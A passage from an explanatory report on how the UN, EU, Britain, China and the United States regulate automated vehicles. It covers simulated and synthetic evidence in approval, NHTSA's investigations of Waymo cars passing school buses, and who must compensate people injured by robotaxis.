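The Netherlands is one of two governments that have proposed going further. In October 2026 it suggested that manufacturers should have an "AI management system" covering the data lifecycle, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. This would be the most direct UN check on synthetic training data so far, because an auditor could ask how the developer chose its generated scenes and compared them with real ones. The Netherlands also presents the system as a way to avoid re-approving each updated model. That use is harder to defend, because a manufacturer could manage its data well and still miss that a retrained model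 had started to exploit a flaw in the simulator.

Japan's paper lists three problems with end-to-end systems: their transparency is limited, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan wants members to agree on the problems first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

Britain and its approval agency have also asked whether an authority could approve an ADS separately from the car, as it can with lights or tyres, because many carmakers will buy their driving system from another company. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model. But the British paper warns that it may be hard to divide the requirements between the two companies, that they may withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A driving policy also depends on where the cameras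 are and how well the brakes work, so the paper still proposes validating the system in vehicles.

None of this will change the rules quickly. Proposed amendments are due by the end of October 2027 and final ones a year later, according to the working group's schedule as reported by GlobalAutoRegs. In the meantime, authorities have a guidance document submitted to the World Forum in November 2026. A May draft, also described by GlobalAutoRegs, explained the requirements without adding obligations.

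### Fully automated vehicles in the EU

In 2022 the EU adopted its own approval rules, Regulation 2022/1426, which originally covered three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them on a fixed route between two points, and automated parking in predefined car parks. A vehicle may also have a manual mode, but it can switch between modes only at a standstill. A car that drives itself on the motorway and then hands control back to the driver while moving comes under UN Regulation No. 157 instead.

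The manufacturer has to submit a safety concept, its explanation of how the design keeps risk acceptable when parts fail, conditions get difficult or the car reaches the edge of its ODD. It must also explain how it selected three kinds of scenario:

- nominal scenarios, which are ordinary interactions with other traffic
- critical scenarios, such as very unlikely events, heavy rain or low sun that dazzles the cameras
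- failure scenarios, in which part of the driving system or vehicle breaks down

Simulation can support the safety concept if the toolchain passes the credibility assessment, but it can't replace the physical tests the regulation lists. The robotaxi company might persuade the authority that its safety concept covers enough situations by simulating a million encounters with pedestrians, but the real car would still have to pass those tests.

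Other vehicle rules may also change which tests can be virtual and which must be physical. At a recent UN workshop, delegates discussed virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests. Britain and the European Commission presented a proposal based on Regulation 185, but members have not yet agreed on levels of credibility and safety margins.

The EU application form also has an entry for the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". In a trained network, the data, the reward and the training process largely determine the logic, so an authority could reasonably expect the manufacturer to describe them here. But describing a dataset is much easier than showing that it was good enough, and the entry sets no standard for synthetic data. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, covers both the application form and the credibility assessment in its interpretation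 of the regulation.

### How far does the AI Act reach?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk AI systems to use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Representativeness would be the hardest of these requirements to meet with generated driving scenes, because a developer may have few real examples to compare them with.

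But these duties don't apply directly to cars. Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by certain older laws, including those on vehicle type approval, from most of the Act. Under Article 109, the Commission must instead take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts detailed rules on automated vehicles under the EU's general vehicle safety law. Regulation 2022/1426 is one such set of rules.

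The Commission could therefore add a requirement like Article 10 to a future version of the regulation. It would have some freedom in doing so, because taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it. Until then, a carmaker can't breach Article 10 merely by training its driving policy on unrealistic simulated rain.

### Authorisation in Britain

Britain adds a separate authorisation decision to type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to start running the full system in the second half of 2027.

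The Act requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles and to use it when judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. The government produced a draft in 2026. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim covers the effect on everyone, so a robotaxi that drives very well but often blocks ambulances might meet the first aim and still make the roads more dangerous.

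The Act doesn't specify how much simulated testing a company may rely on or what data it may train on. Its criminal offences may affect simulated evidence more than its other provisions do. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information that it should have provided. A more serious offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

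Suppose a company knows that its simulated drivers brake 0.7 seconds sooner than real ones, but presents a million clean simulated merges as evidence of safety without disclosing the difference. Prosecutors could argue that it withheld safety information. If nobody at the company had measured the difference, a prosecution would be much harder. The offences therefore give companies a stronger reason to disclose the flaws they know of than to look for new ones. The authority has to give them more reason to look by asking how they validated their simulators.

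### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721:2026, its mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, on 30 July 2026. The standard covers cars, buses and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to existing types from 1 July 2028.

China's representative told UN delegates in January that the national rules build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions. For example, if the person behind the wheel of a level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop within its lane. It must also switch on its hazard lights, let the person intervene and keep automated driving off until someone restarts the vehicle.

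An authority can check a requirement this specific on a test track, which makes it easier to enforce than a general duty to drive like a careful human. But a developer may train its policy to perform the prescribed stop perfectly, and the car may then do less well in situations the standard doesn't describe. Simulation makes it easy to train for the test, because the developer can repeat the test scenario millions of times. Small changes to the road layout or traffic in the authority's test would help show whether the car had learned to stop safely or only to pass the expected version of the test.

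### Is approval an experiment on the public?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that EU Regulation 2022/1426 turns public roads into a continuing experiment. Inspectors can't fully examine a driving system or reproduce in a laboratory everything it will do among other road users. The EU therefore limits systems to an ODD, tests how the whole car behaves in scenarios, and relies on road tests and monitoring after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing a car and using it, leaves the uncertainties unresolved at approval, and makes the public subjects of the experiment.

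The description is largely accurate, but developers can't remove the uncertainty before release, because they can't drive every new version far enough to measure its fatality rate. Monitoring after release is therefore necessary under any rules that allow these cars. Consumer Reports, which often criticizes the industry, welcomed the draft GTR's recognition that oversight must continue after a car goes on sale. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, likewise calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

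The 2022 EU regulation leaves member countries free to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, so a government could allow them in a few quiet districts first and expand later.

But a pedestrian in one of those districts still hasn't agreed to take part in the experiment. In a well-run medical trial, the researchers decide in advance which results would make them stop, and they report what they find. Approval authorities could require the same of a robotaxi company, for instance by setting a rate of near misses at which it must withdraw a software update. Outsiders could also judge the experiment if they had access to the results, which they often don't.

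### Evidence the public can't see

In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Reuters reported that the safety evidence remained secret. Although the system was not approved as an ADS, the United Nations rules on driver assistance also include principles for judging whether simulation toolchains are credible. Without the evidence, outside researchers can't check whether an authority applied such principles well.

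Carmakers have reasons for secrecy. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that the UN rules could put confidential business information and people's privacy at risk. A full safety case would reveal information to competitors, and road recordings show people who never agreed to be recorded.

These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. A company could publish its targets, its test results, the limits of its simulator and the share of its evidence that came from simulation without releasing its code or recordings. Consumer Reports wants accessible safety data and an independent check of each safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer may be the only judge of its own evidence.

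Authorities can also check one another's work in private. They already share approval documents through DETA, a UN database that holds about 153,300 approvals. For cybersecurity, an authority must upload its information at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and other authorities can comment. A similar step for Regulation 185 would let a country that is about to receive thousands of automated cars question the simulated evidence before another country grants approval. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to win approval by choosing the least demanding authority, though the public still wouldn't see the evidence.

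A new UN task force on sharing information about scenarios is due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026. If authorities pooled the scenarios that earlier systems had handled badly, an assessor could test each new car on events its developer hadn't chosen.

### What each regime asks

| Regime | Simulated tests | Synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Count alongside track and road tests. The manufacturer must show that each toolchain is credible and document its limits. | Technology-neutral rules, so it comes in through the SMS and safety case. Members are still discussing whether AI needs its own requirements. |
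| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Can support the safety concept after a credibility assessment, but can't replace the listed physical tests. | The manufacturer describes how it determined the system's logic, which could include training. No specific standard for synthetic data. |
| EU AI Act | Leaves vehicle testing to the type-approval rules. | Article 10 doesn't apply directly to vehicles. The Commission must take it into account in future vehicle rules. |
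| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Sets no quota or limit. Giving false safety information, or withholding it, can be a crime. | Sets no specific rule. Known flaws in the data may count as safety information that the company must disclose. |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Builds on the draft GTR, which combines virtual, track and road tests, and adds more detailed national provisions. | Builds on the same technology-neutral draft. |

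## What can United States regulators demand without prior approval?

In the United States, a company can start selling a self-driving car without federal approval of how safely it drives. The manufacturer itself certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, a system called self-certification. Once the car is on the road, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand crash reports, investigate and push for a recall.

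The federal standards mostly cover equipment, such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's comparison of UN and American rules, notes that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. It is much harder to write an objective standard for good judgement in traffic than for maximum stopping distance. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to the brake standard. According to another law firm, Covington (2026), NHTSA treats whether a car brakes at the right moment as a separate question about the driving system's performance.

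A robotaxi with good brakes can therefore meet the standard even if its driving policy never brakes for pedestrians in dark coats. NHTSA could still act, because manufacturers must also recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers the defect.

### Permission for cars without a steering wheel

A car with no manual controls can't meet some of the standards, so its manufacturer needs an exemption. This is the closest federal law comes to prior approval. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds of exemption. One kind, the special exemption, covers research and demonstrations. NHTSA issued special exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025, and in April 2025 it also opened them to vehicles built in the United States.

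General exemptions allow a company to sell its cars or charge for rides. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest. The company can argue, for example, that its car is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. Since June 2025 NHTSA has attached operating conditions that it can change later, so a company might start with a small, low-speed service and ask to expand. NHTSA could then ask what the company has changed in its driving policy and how it tested the new version.

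Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for exemptions from parts of eight standards and received approval in the summer of 2026. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin, Texas, without going through this process, according to Techdirt, a blog very critical of the company. NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026, when the cars were already in use.

Waymo's Jaguars still have steering wheels and pedals, so they don't need an exemption for lacking them.

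### Which crashes must a company report?

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or driver assistance was active at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out the current terms. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to ADS crashes in which a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, such as those in which they expect the damage to exceed $1,000.

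NHTSA received reports of 517 ADS crashes and 787 driver-assistance crashes between June and December 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. One investigation began after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed the required report five days later.

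In May NHTSA also began investigating Avride, another developer, after reviewing its crash reports and videos. It questioned whether Avride's system could competently change lanes and respond to other vehicles and to stationary objects partly blocking its lane. No federal standard tests these skills, but NHTSA can use its power over defects to examine driving behaviour.

But the order covers only crashes. A car that drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing doesn't trigger a report unless it hits something.

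### What NHTSA can ask in an investigation

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can require the company to answer detailed questions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA asked for video of every incident and a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each possible traffic violation. It also asked for details of all relevant tests and simulations, and of every related design change since March 2020.

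A company that fails to answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a single violation would cost about $10 million a year. A company as large as Waymo could afford that, but NHTSA can also go to court.

NHTSA defined the system under investigation as including software, hardware and data, on or off the vehicle, that contribute to driving. Although no question in the letter mentions training data by name, that definition seems broad enough to include the scenes a driving policy trained on. Retraining the policy would probably also count as a design change, so Waymo would have to describe it if it might be relevant. A developer of an end-to-end system could find it harder to explain particular decisions.

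### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and drove around it. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents.

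The Austin school district, whose buses have cameras, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release of 20 August. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

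This is a typical difficulty with learned behaviour. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this problem until a change elsewhere altered the predictions it relied on. Waymo doesn't say whether the change involved retraining a network, though its driving software relies heavily on learned models. No one has shown that synthetic training data contributed to the problem.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October an internal committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo did not decide on a recall until 2 December, after the school district had complained and Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, had asked whether it planned one. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix, so none had to go to a garage.

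The fix makes staying still for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. Waymo told NHTSA that it released the fix after "successful validation", but its recall report doesn't say what that validation involved, mention retraining or simulation, or give test results. A recall report has to describe the remedy but doesn't have to prove that it works. NHTSA had separately asked Waymo to submit all relevant simulations by 20 January 2026, so Waymo's answer should have included any that it ran to check the fix.

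### Did the fix hold?

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin's count of violations had reached 24 by mid-January, and the district said that some of them came after the update and the recall.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, is examining one from 12 January. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

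The November fix may have worked as Waymo described and still not have prevented this, because a person gave the wrong information. A simulated test of the driving software alone would probably miss the problem, unless it included assistants who sometimes make mistakes. Waymo had defined the defect by one cause, a car wrongly deciding that it was in the way, but NHTSA was investigating any passing of a stopped school bus, whatever the cause.

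The question to the assistant suggests that the car also had low confidence in its reading of the bus's lights. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). A developer would need recordings like these to check whether its simulated buses flash like real ones.

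On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car may pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

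A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars pass fewer than 1 in 10,000. NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but Waymo's recall report doesn't include the number.

Waymo can fairly point out that human drivers pass school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and Waymo's safety board considered rates of human violations when it decided on the recall. But a faulty software release can endanger children at more bus stops than one careless driver, because every car running it could make the same mistake. Philip Koopman complains in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the public had twice heard that the problem was fixed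 while it was still happening.

### When the remedy is to drive less

In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo reduced its operational design domain (ODD) before it had a permanent fix. In one, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA says Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in all the affected vehicles by 20 April. In the other, its cars could enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted motorway driving while it worked on the software. NHTSA describes the planned fix as an update to detect and avoid these zones.

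Reducing the ODD is a sensible first step because it doesn't depend on a new version of the policy being safe, and it gives the developer time to test a fix properly. The flood recall came soon after Waymo showed generated scenes of flooded streets from its new world model. The recall shows that being able to generate floods is not enough to make a car handle them safely. It doesn't establish that the scenes were wrong, because Waymo hasn't said whether its cars trained on such scenes.

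### New rules in preparation

In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN rules, including whether their tests were feasible, whether they conflicted with federal standards and how they might affect innovation. The United States voted for the final text in June, but the vote didn't change American law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules, although the text may influence them.

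NHTSA is instead working on its own requirements for how an ADS drives. It announced the start of this rulemaking on 10 March, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, gave more details in a July interview. The agency aims to identify "behavioral competencies", or driving skills, and write objective tests for them. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said that officials hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term. The Office of Management and Budget's federal agenda lists the work at the "prerule" stage, which comes before a proposed rule, and schedules the first request for comments for October 2026.

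NHTSA might, for example, require a car to stop for a school bus and stay stopped until the bus's lights turn off. An objective test would be easy to enforce, but as with China's prescribed roadside stop, NHTSA would need to vary the details so that developers couldn't train for one exact version. It could do that cheaply in simulation, which NHTSA (2019) listed as one possible way to test cars without manual controls against existing standards. It would then have to decide whether to trust the simulator, as regulators in Europe do.

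NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which dates from 2017. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will release draft chapters one at a time and take comments for at least a year. In October, the agency presented possible topics to a UN group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the topics include safety cases, safety management systems and "advanced testing methodologies". Advice on simulation could fit under the last of these, but companies would be free to ignore it.

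AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for self-driving cars that NHTSA proposed at the end of the Biden administration, would have gone further. Applications would have included independent assessments of a company's safety processes, according to NTEA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. NHTSA withdrew the plan in June 2026. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

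Congress could create stronger duties. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for self-driving cars and let developers remove manual controls. As introduced, it would also require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, though this would do much more for safety if NHTSA also had to read it. The BUILD America 250 Act, a surface transport bill, would set federal safety requirements for self-driving trucks and buses, including incident reports. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give NHTSA a year to decide each exemption request. All three bills were still before Congress in June, when Covington reviewed them.

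### California's permits

States can add their own conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means making the cars available to the public. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides.

Under DMV rules from 2018, a company must try its cars in controlled conditions that resemble its intended ODD before testing them on public roads. For driverless testing, it also needs a communication link to the car and a plan that tells the police and fire services how to deal with the car. For deployment, the company certifies that it is satisfied from its tests that the cars are safe, and summarises its methods, test miles and collisions. It can include simulated tests, but the 2018 rules contain nothing like the EU's credibility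 assessment.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed a stricter system, which it revised that December, so the final terms may differ. A company would have to submit a safety case for driverless testing and for deployment. It would also have to complete 50,000 test miles with a car, or 500,000 with a heavy truck, before moving to the next stage.

That is a useful minimum but weak statistical evidence. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would only show that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. Test driving on that scale would reveal common faults, but the DMV would have to rely on the safety case for rare ones. Much of the evidence in the safety case would probably come from simulation.

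### Does any American rule cover synthetic training data?

No federal safety standard or crash-reporting rule sets requirements for synthetic training data, and California's permit rules don't appear to either. A company can train its driving policy entirely on generated scenes without telling NHTSA. It could have to disclose those scenes in an investigation, but only after something has gone wrong or NHTSA has found another reason to investigate.

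The rules also don't require a company to test in a different simulator from the one it used for training. A mandatory safety case might reveal such choices, but only if reviewers asked about them.

### Is it better to act after the fact?

One advantage of the American system is that companies can fix faults quickly. Waymo updated its whole fleet within 18 days of deciding to fix the school-bus problem. If it had needed approval first, the faulty version might have stayed on the road longer. NHTSA also argues that fixed conditions on exemptions don't suit a technology that keeps changing. And the system produces evidence that no simulator can, such as Waymo's crash record over hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo cites that record in its defence, telling FOX 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human drivers.

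The drawback is that other people are at risk while the company and the regulator learn. The faulty release was in wide use from mid-September to mid-November 2025. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles in that time. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school, and had to ask again in January. No child was hurt in these incidents, partly by luck.

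Regulators can also be slow. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for ideas on how to define and assess the safety of these systems objectively. Six years later, the agency is still at an early stage of writing the tests. In its podcast *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, rejects the idea that regulation kills innovation and cites the history of aviation.

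But prior approval might not have prevented the school-bus problem. Waymo's system had already driven more than 100 million miles when the August release introduced the fault, so approving an earlier version would have made no difference. A check on each major update would have been more likely to catch it. Waymo could run every new release through thousands of simulated encounters with stopped school buses, and NHTSA could require it to report the results. This would probably have exposed the August fault if the simulated buses stayed still long enough for the system to treat them as obstructions.

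## Who has to compensate the person injured?

A recall may stop a faulty car from hitting anyone else, but it doesn't pay the medical bills of someone it has already hit. To be compensated, that person has to find someone who is legally liable. Countries differ greatly on who that is and what the injured person has to prove.

Suppose the night-time robotaxi hits a woman in a dark coat. Its driving policy learned about pedestrians from simulated scenes in which dark coats reflected more light than real ones do, so the car noticed her too late. Several parties might have to pay:

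| Possible payer | Why it might have to pay |
|---|---|
| Vehicle owner | Some countries make the owner liable for harm the vehicle does. An owner may also have neglected repairs or updates. |
| Fleet operator | It often owns the cars, and it is responsible for mistakes by its staff, such as remote assistants. |
| Insurer | It covers what the owner or operator owes, or the law makes it pay the victim directly. |
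| Manufacturer | It sold or used a defective vehicle, even if another company made the defective part. |
| Software developer | It supplied a defective driving policy, or was careless in training or testing it. |

One company can appear in the table several times. Waymo, for example, develops its driving system and runs robotaxis with it, though other companies build the cars.

### Three routes to compensation

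To win a claim for negligence, the injured person must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. This is fairly easy if a person made an obvious mistake. If a child had been hurt after Waymo's remote assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals, the family could have argued that the assistant was careless and that the employer was responsible. The woman in the dark coat would have a harder time, because she might have to show that a careful developer would have compared the simulated coats in its training data with real ones.

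Some countries also make the vehicle's owner or insurer pay even if no one was at fault. The victim then has to show little more than that the vehicle injured her.

The remaining route is product liability, which makes a company pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. The victim has to prove the defect, but not that the company was careless. Whether that proof involves the training data depends on how the law defines a defect and which defect she alleges.

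### Where the owner or insurer pays first

Germany's system is one of the simplest for victims. Under its Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, must compensate anyone injured by its operation, even if nobody did anything wrong. A robotaxi's keeper would normally be the fleet operator. The keeper isn't liable if the injury was caused by force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented, but a fault in the vehicle doesn't count. Keepers must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

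The keeper's liability is capped at €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused them. That should be enough to compensate one pedestrian, but perhaps not a coach full of passengers. Victims need another way to claim any losses above the cap.

The woman in the dark coat therefore doesn't have to mention simulated coats to be compensated. They could matter later if the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer or the developer, because it would have to prove that one of them was liable.

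Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate people injured in an accident caused by an insured automated vehicle while it was driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the injured people, such as the manufacturer. The Act also protects someone riding in their own self-driving car, who would otherwise have no negligent driver to sue. But the insurer can refuse to pay for the car owner's own injuries if they resulted from failing to install an update that the owner knew was critical to safety.

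The victim must still show that the automated vehicle at least partly caused the accident. If a cyclist rides into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the insurer will probably owe nothing. The insurer may also owe less if the victim was careless. The scheme covers only vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving, so someone hit by a car with driver assistance usually has to prove that its driver was negligent.

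Making the insurer pay first gets money to victims sooner, but it may weaken the pressure on developers. Suppose an insurer pays £40,000 for a broken leg, and proving that the simulator was at fault would cost £300,000 in experts' fees. The insurer will probably absorb the loss and raise its premiums. But an insurer that has compensated 20 pedestrians who wore dark coats may notice the pattern and have enough at stake to sue.

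China may also keep the insurer as the first payer. Its legislature began reviewing a new traffic law in August 2026. According to an unofficial translation of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, the insurer would pay for crash injuries up to the limit of the compulsory insurance. If a vehicle hits a pedestrian who was not at fault, the "motor vehicle party" would owe the rest. That party would owe less if the pedestrian was partly at fault, and no more than 10 per cent if the party itself was not at fault.

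The chapters on crashes and automated vehicles don't define who the motor vehicle party is when the car drives itself. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 million yuan, the insurance covers 200,000, and she was 30 per cent to blame for stepping out carelessly. If the motor vehicle party was also at fault, it might owe about 70 per cent of the remaining 800,000 yuan, or 560,000. But if the motor vehicle party is an owner sitting in the back seat, the owner could claim to be blameless and offer at most 10 per cent, or 80,000. To get more, the pedestrian might have to prove that the car was defective.

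*China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) describes the draft as making carmakers liable for both crashes and traffic violations when a level 3 system is active. The draft's text covers only violations. The manufacturer or importer must deal with those committed while the system is driving, unless it can prove that the system had nothing to do with them. Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) also describes the rule as covering violations. A finding that the car ran a red light would presumably help a victim prove fault, but it wouldn't by itself make the manufacturer compensate her. The draft leaves the details of compulsory insurance for automated vehicles to the State Council, China's cabinet, so later rules could fill some of these gaps.

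### What is a defective design in the United States?

The United States has no national system like Germany's or Britain's. Some states require insurance that pays medical bills up to a limit regardless of fault, but for larger losses the victim usually has to prove negligence or a defect.

American law distinguishes between manufacturing and design defects. A car has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, for example because a worker left out a bolt. It has a design defect if it was built as intended but the design is too dangerous. A flaw that a driving policy learned from simulated scenes is normally a design defect, because every car in the fleet runs the same network. A lawyer could perhaps argue for a manufacturing defect if a software error had mislabelled the training scenes, since the developer never intended the network to learn from wrong labels.

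Courts use two main tests for design defects, and states differ in which they allow. According to the defence law firm WSHB, plaintiffs in Florida may use either.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The woman in the dark coat could argue that people expect a robotaxi to notice a pedestrian in the road at night, whatever she is wearing. Her argument is about the car's behavior, so she doesn't have to explain what caused it.

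Expectations are less clear in more complicated situations. Few people have a view on what a robotaxi should do if a mattress falls off a lorry while a motorcycle is overtaking. California courts restrict the consumer expectations test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors can judge whether a car should stop for a pedestrian without understanding its neural network, just as they can judge a human driver without understanding the driver's brain. A robotaxi company would probably still argue that neural networks are beyond everyday experience.

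The risk-utility test compares a design's risks with its benefits. In many states, the victim must also identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. In its simplest form, the test is whether

cost of the alternative < harm it would prevent.

Suppose lidar would add $1,000 to the cost of each of 100,000 cars, or $100 million in total, and would prevent 40 serious injuries over the cars' lifetimes. If each injury does $4 million of harm, lidar would prevent $160 million of harm, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. If lidar would prevent only 20 injuries, the benefit would be $80 million, and the company could defend leaving it out. Juries don't have to calculate this precisely, and they can consider other things, such as how lidar would affect the car's usefulness.

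The company may have used its own simulator to estimate the number of injuries. If the simulated coats are too bright, the simulated cameras will detect nearly everyone, and lidar will seem to add almost nothing. The error that caused the crash would then also make the safer design with lidar look like a waste of money.

For a learned driving policy, the victim could propose several alternatives:

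| Alternative design | What she would have to show | Does she need the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Different training data, such as real recordings of people in dark coats | A policy trained on it would have stopped in time, without driving much worse elsewhere | Yes |
| Another sensor, such as lidar | It would have detected her early enough, at a reasonable cost | Usually not |
| A separate monitor that checks each path | It would have stopped the car, without too much unnecessary braking | Usually not |
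| A smaller operational design domain (ODD), such as lower speeds at night | The car would have avoided her or hit her more gently, and would still have been useful | No |

Different training data is the most natural alternative but the hardest to prove. Retraining can change how the car drives everywhere, so an expert might have to train a second policy and test it in thousands of situations. The expert would need the company's software and data, a lot of computing power and a simulator that both sides trust. If the proposed alternative is lidar, the expert may be able to point to another company's robotaxi that already uses it.

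The other alternatives also have drawbacks. A company could reasonably argue that a monitor like Argus would cause crashes of its own because it makes many unnecessary takeovers.

### Judging the car as a driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, the safety engineer, have proposed treating the automated driving system (ADS) as a driver in negligence cases. A court would ask whether a human who drove as the car did would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would have to pay. Someone injured by a robotaxi that ran a red light would have to prove that it ran the light, but would not have to identify the fault in its software.

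This would help most with smaller injuries. Suppose a self-driving car hits a woman, who breaks her wrist and loses $30,000. No sensible lawyer would spend $300,000 on experts to look for an error in the training data. If a human driver had hit her, the case would need little more than a police report and a witness, and it is hard to see why she should have to do more because the car had no driver.

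A human standard also has a weakness, because machines and people fail in different ways. A careful person might not see a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road. If a robotaxi's lidar detected her 80 metres away but its planning software didn't respond, the human standard could clear the company of liability for an easily preventable crash. Courts would therefore still need product liability alongside the new rule.

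A human driver who has spent 30 years on the road without an accident still has to pay after carelessly hitting someone. Similarly, a company would have to pay for crashes even if its cars were much safer than human drivers overall. Companies may object to this, but a company whose cars crash less often would also pay fewer claims per mile.

### Benavides v. Tesla

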